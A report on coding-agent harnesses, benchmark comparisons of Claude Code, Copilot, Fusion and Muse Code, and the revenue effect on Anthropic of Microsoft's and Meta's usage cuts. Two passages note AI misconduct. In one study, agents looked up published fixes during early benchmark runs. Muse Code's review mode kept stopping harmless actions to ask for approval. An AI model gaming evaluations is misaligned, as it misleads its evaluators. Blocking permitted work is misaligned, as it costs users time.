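A coding tool, which researchers often call a harness, gathers files and runs commands. It may also divide a large job among sub-agents, separate sessions that work in parallel, and it needs a way to recover when a command fails or the model stops halfway. Microsoft adapts Copilot to each model it offers. According to Visual Studio Code's *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (2026), Claude and GPT models use different commands to edit files, and model companies often give Microsoft early versions of their models so that it can start adjusting Copilot before a release.

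The best evidence on how much the tool matters comes from Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026). They ran seven models in Claude Code and two open-source tools, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple tool that does little more than let the model type commands. Their main benchmark is a set of real bugs from open-source Python projects. Liu and Han cut off internet access because many agents had looked up the published fix in early runs. They also repeated identical runs, because a model can fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next.

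The table gives their results for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Tool | Solved of the 45 hardest tasks | Solved of 391 other tasks | Average cost of a hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 36, 37 and 36 in three runs | 95.1% | $0.42 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 37 | 93.1% | $0.39 |
| OpenCode | 38 | 93.4% | $0.39 |

Claude Code's lead of about two points on the easier tasks could have been chance. Across all the models, switching tools typically changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, no more than running the same tool again, while switching models changed 26%. Liu and Han also tested Claude Code without its file-editing commands and, separately, a version from a year earlier. Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score in both tests, although with 45 tasks they could reveal only a large difference.

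The tool did matter in some pairings. With one of the Qwen models, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two tools. One likely reason is that OpenCode stopped when the model's answer hit a length limit, which lost it 33 attempts, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to continue. But OpenCode did best on the hard tasks with a DeepSeek model, so a tool's result with one model doesn't reliably predict its result with another.

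Liu and Han did not test Copilot CLI or Muse Code. GitHub compared Copilot CLI with Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and with OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On five benchmarks, GitHub found "effective parity" in the number of tasks solved, and Copilot CLI used fewer tokens in most cases. With the Claude models, Copilot CLI did better than Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark Liu and Han used, and worse on SkillsBench, which tests how well an agent uses written instructions for particular jobs.

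GitHub was testing its own product, and on the smaller benchmarks it reported the best of five runs rather than the average. It also gave all the tools the same settings and switched off some optional features, so the results may not match what users get. But its finding of parity fits the results of Liu and Han, who had no product to sell.

### Why engineers preferred Claude Code

Microsoft's engineers had about five months to compare Claude Code with Copilot CLI before the company decided to cancel most of one division's Claude Code licences. The Decoder, drawing on The Verge, reported that Copilot CLI was less popular and still had significant feature gaps. It did not list the missing features, so it is hard to tell which ones GitHub has since added. Microsoft's executives may have had doubts about Copilot too, since the company had considered buying Cursor, a start-up with its own coding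 tool.

Microsoft's engineers were clearly not unusual in choosing Claude Code. *Skill Roulette* (2026), a paper on coding agents, cites a survey from early 2026 of 906 readers of The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter. Claude Code was the tool they used most, and it had overtaken GitHub Copilot within eight months of its release. These readers may, however, take up new tools faster than most programmers.

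A coding tool can solve as many tasks as another and still be more annoying to use. Benchmarks usually let the agent run alone and check the result at the end, while an engineer has to wait for it, read what it is doing and catch its mistakes. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source tools on 50 tasks. For each model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between tools, but the tools failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, while OpenHands submitted a wrong solution in 14 of 100 attempts, leaving the user to find the error.

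Vats and Golev also report that one tool used 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Part of that gap probably comes from how the tools count tokens. Goose's total works out to roughly 750 tokens a turn, which is too few to include the earlier conversation that a coding tool normally resends. Liu and Han found a cost difference of only about 8% for Opus 5.5.

Some of Microsoft's engineers may also have been comparing different models without meaning to. When Copilot CLI began choosing models automatically in April, GitHub (2026) listed Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two OpenAI models as examples of those it would use, but did not mention Opus, Anthropic's stronger line. An engineer who ran Opus in Claude Code and let Copilot choose its own model could have blamed Copilot for the weaker model's mistakes.

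GitHub updated Copilot CLI often after the move. In August it added controls for managing sub-agents and a command for rewinding a session. Later that month it rebuilt the program's core in the programming language Rust and reported that it ran much faster. According to GitHub's release notes, Copilot CLI began to apply content exclusions at the start of September. These settings let a company keep sensitive code away from the model. In May, Rajesh Jha had named security requirements as a reason for moving to Copilot CLI, so it is surprising that the public version lacked this protection for two months after his engineers' deadline. Microsoft's internal version may have had it earlier.

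GitHub introduced Copilot Projects and Copilot Automations at its annual conference on 28 October. Projects keeps the goals and history of a long job in one place and distributes tasks among agents, while Automations is for jobs that a team repeats. El Español's *GitHub refuerza Copilot combinando modelos de IA y reforzando su infraestructura* (2026) describes both. Such additions may not help engineers finish more work. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one coding tool, in which the success rate did not rise significantly with the model held fixed, while token use nearly doubled.

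### How Copilot Fusion combines models

The conference's main announcement was Copilot Fusion. It appears in Copilot's list of models, but it is a system that selects models for each task and can make them work together. The user sets only the effort level, choosing Standard for everyday coding, High for harder problems or Max for the hardest.

Suppose a developer asks Fusion to fix the web page that shows the wrong date to visitors in Australia. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion*, an account of the research version released in September, says the system aims for the simplest workflow likely to succeed. If the job looks simple, one model does all of it. In a second workflow, which GitHub calls a cascade, a cheaper model tries first, and a quality check determines whether to accept its fix or bring in a stronger model. In the third, called critique, one model drafts the fix, a model from a different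 family reviews it but can't change any files, and the first model revises its draft once.

A cascade saves money if the cheap model succeeds often enough. In the earlier pricing example, the cheap model costs $1.50 per task and Opus 5.5 costs $4.90. If the check accepts 70% of the cheap model's fixes, Opus does the other 30%, and the average task costs $1.50 plus $1.47, or $2.97. That is 39% less than using Opus for everything, before the cost of the check. Anthropic would receive $1.47 per task instead of $4.90. If the check accepted less than about 31% of the fixes, the cascade would cost more than using Opus for everything.

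Fusion thus lets a company replace Claude Code completely and still buy Claude for the work where it is worth the price. Customers pay each model's standard rate, and their administrators decide which models Fusion may use, according to The Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*. A company could also exclude Claude. GitHub has not published how much of Fusion's work goes to Anthropic's models, and nobody has reported which models Microsoft allows for its own staff. Fusion came out three weeks after The Information's article, too late to have caused the cuts the article described.

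Automatic selection also keeps AT&T, an early customer, from paying for a powerful model when developers do routine work. Hari Pokhrel, an engineer there, said developers often choose such a model for a hard task and forget to switch back, according to The Free Press Journal's report on the launch.

In GitHub's tests, the September version of HydraFusion scored 4.9 points higher than Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, at an estimated 67% lower cost. On DeepSWE, which has harder tasks in large projects, it scored 1.5 points lower and cost 36% less. But GitHub had repeatedly adjusted the system on these same benchmarks and published the best version's results, so the scores are probably somewhat higher than it would achieve on new tasks. The September version also worked best when the user gave the whole job in one request, and many engineers don't work with an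 agent that way.

For the October release, GitHub used the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Fusion Max scored 60, but news reports disagree about whether Claude Code, running Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, scored higher. Mynavi News' *GitHub Copilot Fusion一般提供開始、Claude Codeに迫る性能でコストは約半分* (2026) gives Claude Code 62, while Bhatia's *GitHub to developers* gives it 58. According to Mynavi News, Fusion cost $5.59 per task and took 36 minutes, while Claude Code cost $11.42 and took 60 minutes.

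The comparison is between a combination of models and one of the most expensive ways to run Claude Code, so it does not show that Copilot is the better tool. Claude Code users could also cut their bills by choosing a lower effort setting or a cheaper Claude model. The savings also vary with the test. El Español reports another GitHub claim that Fusion Max completes more tasks than the leading model at up to about 1.1 times its cost.

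### Muse Code from August to October

Meta released a test version of Muse Code on 5 August. Like Claude Code, it runs in a terminal, a window for typed commands, and it can plan a change, write the code and check the result. SiliconANGLE's *Meta takes on Anthropic and OpenAI with its first AI coding agent* (2026) describes how it starts several sub-agents for a big job, each with its own working copy of the project so that they do not overwrite one another's files. According to Reporter.gr, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, told an interviewer that Muse Code could be an excellent choice for many kinds of work, "especially" on cost. He did not present it as the best tool available.

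The first version of Muse Code used Muse Spark 1.2, which did fairly poorly in an independent test. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites, gave 17 models 21 programming tasks, with three attempts at each. Muse Spark 1.2 succeeded in 76% of its attempts, the same as Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that anyone can download. Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 shared first place with 92%. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that the newer version 1.3 was reaching Muse Code on 2 September, the day the Rails project published these scores.

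GPT-5.6 Sol, Microsoft's new default, scored 84% on the Rails test, below Opus 5 (92%) but above Opus 4.8 (79%). An engineer who used Opus 4.8 in the spring and accepted the new default in the summer may not have noticed any loss. But Opus 5 was on sale by early August, so staying with Claude would soon have given that engineer a better model. The gap between Sol and Opus 5 is about five attempts out of 63, which could partly be luck.

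On 12 October Meta added two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Muse Code with Wonder Full matched Claude Code running Opus 5.5 in Journal du Net's bug hunt, described earlier. The reviewers hid the five bugs in python-slugify, a library of about 200 lines that turns text into web addresses. They removed the project's history, blocked internet access, and counted a bug as fixed only if the original tests, which neither agent had seen, passed again. Muse Code also found a sixth bug that the reviewers had not planted.

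It did much worse when the instructions left aesthetic choices to it. Journal du Net asked it for a futuristic web page and a ten-second promotional video for an imaginary company with data centres in orbit. The page's text made sense, but the satellites spun far too fast and the continents looked like blobs. The video resembled slides that changed too quickly to read, and the reviewers judged it far below what Claude Opus 5.5 could produce. They had given Google's Gemini 4 the same two tasks in an earlier test and found its web page much better.

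Muse Code itself was unfinished, with no extension for code editors, no desktop or mobile app, and no cloud agents that keep working after the user closes the laptop. Its automatic review mode kept stopping harmless actions to ask for approval, so the reviewers could not leave Muse Code alone with a long task, which they could do with Claude Code or Codex. Journal du Net concluded that it was not yet good enough for programmers to use every day as an assistant.

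The frequent approval requests would matter more to Meta's engineers than the ugly web page, because many of them run agents for hours and few design pages from scratch. But the version they use may differ from the public one. One bug hunt in a 200-line library also can't show how well either tool would handle a fault that spans hundreds of files in Meta's code.

### How the October models compare

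The Wonder models scored higher than Claude on DeepSWE 1.1 in Meta's own tests, according to ASCII's *Meta、いきなりフロンティアAIモデル競争へ Opus 5.5やAstraを上回るベンチマークも*. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* adds results, apparently also from Meta, on SWE-Marathon, which has longer coding tasks. It also includes independent scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, but that index measures general ability rather than coding.

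| Test | Muse Wonder | Muse Wonder Full | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (Meta's figures) | 78.8 | 79.0 | 74.2 | 74.1 |
| SWE-Marathon (apparently Meta's figures) | Not given | 57.5 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis) | 52 | 56 | 58 | 53 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both beat Wonder Full on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so even the coding results are mixed. The general index does not settle the question, because Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first in the Rails test but scored 53 on the index, three points below Wonder Full. The results are still a large improvement for Meta, whose model had finished 16 points behind Claude in the Rails test only weeks earlier.

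Artificial Analysis also tests complete coding agents. Its Coding Agent Index averages three benchmarks, which cover changes to real software projects, command-line work and questions about unfamiliar code. In the first, a change earns points only if it passes checks of whether the project's maintainers would accept it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. That is closer to what an employer wants than passing a set of tests. Journal du Net, citing Artificial Analysis, reports that Muse Code with the weaker Wonder model ranks behind Google's Antigravity tool running Gemini 4.

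The index scores a tool, a model and their settings together, so a high score could come from any of them. Artificial Analysis changed two of the three benchmarks in November, so newer scores cannot be compared with the ones GitHub used to promote Fusion in October.

None of these tests includes MetaCode, because Meta does not let outsiders use it. If MetaCode offers Claude models, the studies of other tools suggest it could solve about as many tasks as Claude Code. If it runs mostly on Muse, its quality depends on that model, which has changed several times since June, when Meta considered its own models unable to compete with the best.

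### What happened to the engineers' work

Neither Microsoft nor Meta has published data comparing its engineers' work before and after the change. Useful measures would include how long a typical fix takes, how many changes engineers later undo, and how often customers run into new bugs.

Microsoft could make a fairly good internal comparison if other divisions kept Claude Code longer than Experiences and Devices did. It could check whether the quality or speed of work changed only in Experiences and Devices. The comparison would only work for a few weeks, because the summer switch to GPT-5.6 Sol affected everyone. In August, Copilot also did not record which model had written which code, so it would be harder to trace a later problem to the new default. At Meta, the layoffs and transfers in May would make any comparison between spring and autumn less reliable.

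A rise in the amount of code would prove little about whether the in-house tools can replace Claude Code, because output was growing almost everywhere, whichever tool a company used. The Free Press Journal reported that more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) across GitHub in September began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March.

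## What did the cuts mean for Anthropic?

In early October 2026, the cuts were probably costing Anthropic 2% to 4% of its revenue, mostly because of Meta. Anthropic's growth had slowed sharply that summer, but the cuts can explain only part of the slowdown. In November, investors bought Anthropic's shares at a price above the range it had proposed. Microsoft still resold Claude, supplied Anthropic with computing power and held a stake in the company.

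### How much Anthropic relied on a few customers

Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which draws on a confidential copy. Revenue that year was $4.59 billion, so each customer paid about $550 million.

According to the public version of the prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the nine months to 30 September 2026. The five largest together accounted for about 25%. These figures combine the spring, when Meta was still encouraging heavy use of AI, with the summer, when it was steering staff away from Claude.

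The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October. It left third-quarter revenue blank, and Anthropic added the figure on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) puts revenue for the first nine months of the year at $33.24 billion. The 10% limit is therefore $3.32 billion for any one customer. The five largest customers together paid about $8.3 billion, an average of $1.66 billion each.

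The lower percentages don't mean that Anthropic's biggest customers spent less than in 2025. A customer could have paid six times as much in nine months as either of the top two paid in all of 2025 and still have stayed under 10%.

Meta was probably not one of those two largest customers, since its engineers began using Claude Code heavily only in early 2026. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* ("Anthropic's prospectus tells all"; 程, 2026) reports that some investors guess the two were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If they are right, Microsoft was already one of Anthropic's two largest customers, but because it sells Copilot rather than because its own employees used Claude.

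The figures also depend on how Anthropic accounts for sales through cloud companies' marketplaces, which brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. According to Reuters, Anthropic signs contracts directly with the businesses that use Claude, sets the prices and books the full amount as revenue. The cloud company collects the money and keeps a fee, which Anthropic records as a marketing cost. Reuters calculated that the fee averaged about 16 cents per dollar in 2025.

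When a hospital buys Claude through Microsoft's marketplace, Anthropic therefore probably counts the hospital, not Microsoft, as the customer in these figures. Otherwise, the percentages would be hard to reconcile with the 10% limit, because if three cloud companies share 48% of revenue, at least one of them must have 16% or more. But Microsoft is presumably the customer when it pays for its own engineers' use or for the Claude models inside Copilot.

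OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's way of counting revenue inflates the total by billions of dollars. Subtracting the fees would lower the total by about 8%, too little to change the estimates of the loss much.

### What the two companies stopped paying

Microsoft cut its projected $1 billion in annual spending on Claude by a third, or about $330 million. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate, so the cut was about 0.5% of its revenue. In October, Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion to $81 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic added about as much annual revenue each day as Microsoft had cut.

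Meta's projected spending of up to $10 billion a year equals 15% of the same base. But Meta can't have paid at that rate for long, because four months at $833 million a month would have used up the $3.32 billion that the 10% limit allows for nine months.

The limit also means that Meta paid at most $369 million a month on average. In late August, The New York Times' sources said it was paying hundreds of millions of dollars a month. Unless August was unusually expensive, they probably meant between $200 million and $400 million.

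The prospectus also helps narrow down what Meta was spending in the spring. The highest estimate of the cost of the tokens on its internal leaderboard was $900 million for the 30 days to early April. Anthropic's revenue from all its customers was $4.73 billion in the first quarter, or about $1.6 billion a month, and Meta is unlikely to have provided more than half of that. The two lower estimates, $221 million and $300 million, are easier to believe, though they would still be 14% to 19% of an average month's revenue.

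Most of Anthropic's growth from March to April must have come from customers other than Meta, though Alberto had suspected in the spring that Meta was driving the company's growth alone. Anthropic's run rate rose from $19 billion in March to about $30 billion in April, which is about $917 million more a month. Even if Meta's whole bill had been new in April, the lower estimates of that bill would cover only a quarter to a third of the increase, though that is still a large share for one customer.

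By the third quarter, Meta was much less important to Anthropic because of those other customers. A monthly bill of $200 million to Meta would have been about 3.5% of Anthropic's revenue.

Meta reportedly spent $105 million on Claude Code in 28 days around the start of October. Compared with the spring figures, that is an estimated drop of $109 million to $188 million per 30 days, or $1.3 billion to $2.3 billion a year. The true drop would be smaller if the leaderboard included other companies' models or if Meta still used Claude a lot outside Claude Code, and larger if spending peaked after April.

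| Basis of the estimate | Loss per year | Share of annualised third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, a third of its projection | $0.33 billion | 0.5% |
| Meta, fall from the lower spring estimate | $1.3 billion | 1.9% |
| Meta, fall from the higher one ($300 million) | $2.3 billion | 3.4% |
| Meta, if it had paid the most the 10% limit allows and then stopped | $4.4 billion | 6.5% |
| Meta, gap between $10 billion and $200 million a month | $7.6 billion | 11.2% |

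The last row mostly measures money that Anthropic never received. It matters only if Anthropic had planned on that revenue, and no source reports that it had.

With Microsoft included, the estimates based on spring spending come to between $1.7 billion and $2.6 billion a year, so TechRadar's "billions" are just about possible at an annual rate. The effect on profit would be smaller, because Anthropic would avoid the cost of running its models for the lost requests. It could also use the freed capacity to serve other customers, and in June it had been looking for more capacity.

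### The slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after growing by 144% in the second, according to Shetti and Basil's Reuters article *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*. The table compares each quarter of 2026 with the one before. The first-quarter figures come from subtracting published totals.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth | Increase | Operating result |
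|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | 131% | $2.7 billion | Loss of $1.67 billion |
| Second | $11.56 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| Third | $16.96 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion | Loss of $567 million |

To grow by 144% again, Anthropic would have needed revenue of $28.2 billion in the third quarter, over $11 billion more than it had. The cuts at Meta and Microsoft were much smaller than that shortfall. Even if they had amounted to $2.6 billion a year and taken full effect on 1 July, they would have cost Anthropic $650 million in the quarter. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. If Meta had been paying at its projected $10 billion pace, revenue would still have grown by at most about 63%.

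The cuts look more important when growth is measured in dollars. Revenue grew by $1.4 billion less in the third quarter than in the second, and $650 million would be nearly half of that difference. Dollars may be the fairer measure, because no company could have kept growing by 144% a quarter for long. Four more quarters at that rate would have taken Anthropic's revenue to over $400 billion a quarter. But $650 million is a high estimate, since both companies were still making their cuts during the summer.

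Other explanations for the slowdown concern Anthropic's customers as a whole. The newsletter thezvi attributes much of it to the models, saying that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that Anthropic's data retention rules held back Fable. It also mentions claims that customers' AI use falls seasonally in the third quarter.

Opus 5 shared first place in the Ruby on Rails test in September, so its benchmark results don't explain why people would dislike it. They may have disliked its price, its speed or how it behaved in long sessions.

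Analysts cited by Inc. Russia blamed weaker corporate demand and a price war with OpenAI. The article also cites a Mavvrik survey of nearly 400 companies, one in four of which had postponed or cancelled AI projects. But Mavvrik ran the survey in April and May, during Anthropic's fastest-growing quarter. Cancelled projects hadn't stopped its growth then, though the companies may have cut their use of Claude only later. A price war would reduce revenue even if customers used as many tokens as before.

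October's growth fits the explanation about models better than the one about demand. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated Anthropic's run rate at $65 billion in late July, and Anthropic reported about $71 billion for the end of September. If the two figures are comparable, the company added roughly $3 billion a month in August and September, then $10 billion in October. Opus 5.5 was on sale by the end of October. Companies worried about their AI bills are unlikely to have stopped worrying within a month, although Opus 5.5's lower prices may have helped.

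These explanations also overlap with the cuts. When a Microsoft engineer moved from Claude to GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic lost revenue from one of its largest accounts, both because of the customer's cost controls and because a competitor's model replaced Claude.

Anthropic doesn't publish revenue by customer, so its totals don't separate Meta and Microsoft from everyone else. Its customer concentration figures for 2026 cover nine months as a single period. Its net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers pay now with what the same customers paid a year earlier, doesn't isolate the two companies either. It was about 900% at the end of September, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Meta could have raised that figure even after halving its Claude Code users, if it had spent little on Claude in September 2025.

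Computing costs are a more obvious cause of the operating loss. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure in the first half of the year and another $5 billion on computing in the third quarter, The Business Times reported, and it earned less revenue for each dollar of capacity. Its operating result worsened by $1.54 billion from one quarter to the next. Even if all of the $650 million had been profit, the cuts would account for less than half of that.

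Anthropic could easily absorb a loss of this size, since it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Wider cuts would be more serious, because Anthropic had also committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and it must pay for many of these commitments even if customers leave. If its five largest customers all cut their spending by a third, Anthropic would lose about 8% of its revenue.

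### Anthropic's response and the listing

Anthropic does not appear to have commented on the October report. The summaries in The Free Press Journal, Asianet Newsable and TechRadar contain no statement from the company.

The closest thing to an answer is in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company warned investors that many of its biggest customers had no long-term contracts and could reduce or stop their spending. It also said it expected to keep relying on a limited number of customers. But Reuters had described the first of these warnings on 30 September, five days before The Information's article, so it was not a reaction to the news. Companies routinely list such risks in a prospectus.

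Investors seem to have reacted more to the quarterly results than to the cuts. When Anthropic presented its third-quarter revenue at an October meeting, some lowered their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, which cites Reuters. AI shares in general were falling that week, so the results may not have been the only reason.

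Anthropic then proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. On 18 November it set the final price at $83 and raised the number of shares offered from 825 million to 980 million. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026) gives 19 November as the first day of trading. The sale was worth about $81 billion, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders.

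The price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, based on roughly 16.9 billion shares, including those that employees and others may still receive. That was well below the $2 trillion that investors had discussed in September. But the cuts had been public for six weeks when investors agreed to the $83 price. They had ordered several times as many shares as were available, so any fear of losing Meta and Microsoft was not strong enough to spoil the sale.

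### Microsoft as a seller of Claude and a shareholder

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic, sell it Azure capacity and offer Claude to Microsoft's cloud customers through Foundry. Outlook Business' *Anthropic to Draw $15 Bn from Microsoft, Nvidia* reported that Claude would also stay in Microsoft's Copilot products, and that the deal made it available on all three leading cloud platforms. Satya Nadella said the companies would increasingly be "customers of each other", according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft, Nvidia To Invest Up To $15 Billion In Anthropic*.

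The cuts to employees' use changed one part of this arrangement. Asianet Newsable reported that in October Microsoft was still spending heavily on Claude for the Copilot features it sells. Anthropic also still owed Microsoft the money for Azure.

Microsoft then agreed in November to buy more Anthropic shares, joining six other companies in a private placement (a direct sale of shares outside the public offering) worth $26 billion in total. The buyers would pay the same price as the public but receive shares without voting rights. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round* quotes the agreement from the prospectus.

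Reports differ on whether the prospectus specified how much Microsoft would invest. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* gives the amount as $1 billion and cites the filing, while Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO* says the filing gave no amounts for individual companies. The seven amounts in Financial Express add up to $26 billion. The passage NDTV Profit quotes from the prospectus gives only the total, so the breakdown may appear elsewhere in the document.

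At $83 a share, Microsoft's $1 billion buys about 12 million shares, or less than 0.1% of Anthropic, which gives Microsoft little influence. But the investment is three times the amount Microsoft had cut from its yearly forecast for employees' use of Claude, and a company that expected Claude to fail would have had no reason to make it.

Microsoft's decisions about its customers' use of Claude could affect Anthropic far more than the cuts to its own employees' use. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that cloud companies might favor their own products on price or placement. Microsoft had already made GPT-5.6 the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot in July. Nobody has published how much Claude revenue comes from Copilot or through Foundry, so the size of that risk is unknown.

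### The talks about Meta's computing power

In June, Anthropic offered to rent up to $10 billion of computing capacity from Meta, which would have made it a customer of Meta as well as a supplier. According to *Meta, Anthropic in talks for potential $10 billion compute lease deal*, a July Reuters story in The Indian Express, Anthropic would pay in monthly instalments over two years, and the companies could end the agreement early.

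At the full amount, Anthropic would pay Meta about $417 million a month. That is more than Meta spent on Claude, which was at most $369 million a month on average.

The talks were at an early stage in July and might not lead to a deal. They were complicated by Meta's lack of an existing business that sold computing power. *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure* (Duffy, 2026) reported that a source had told CNN any specific figures were speculative. Both companies declined to comment. Mark Zuckerberg had said in May that other companies asked to buy capacity almost every week, but that Meta had not sold any because it had its own use for it.

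It is unclear whether the talks produced an agreement. Kahawatungu's summary of the October prospectus lists computing contracts worth roughly $637 billion in total with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda, but none with Meta. This suggests that there was no large agreement with Meta by then, though a smaller one could be missing from the list. The list is evidently incomplete, because it omits an $11.6 billion deal that, according to Asianet Newsable's *Stocktwits AI Roundup*, Anthropic had agreed with Akamai in September.
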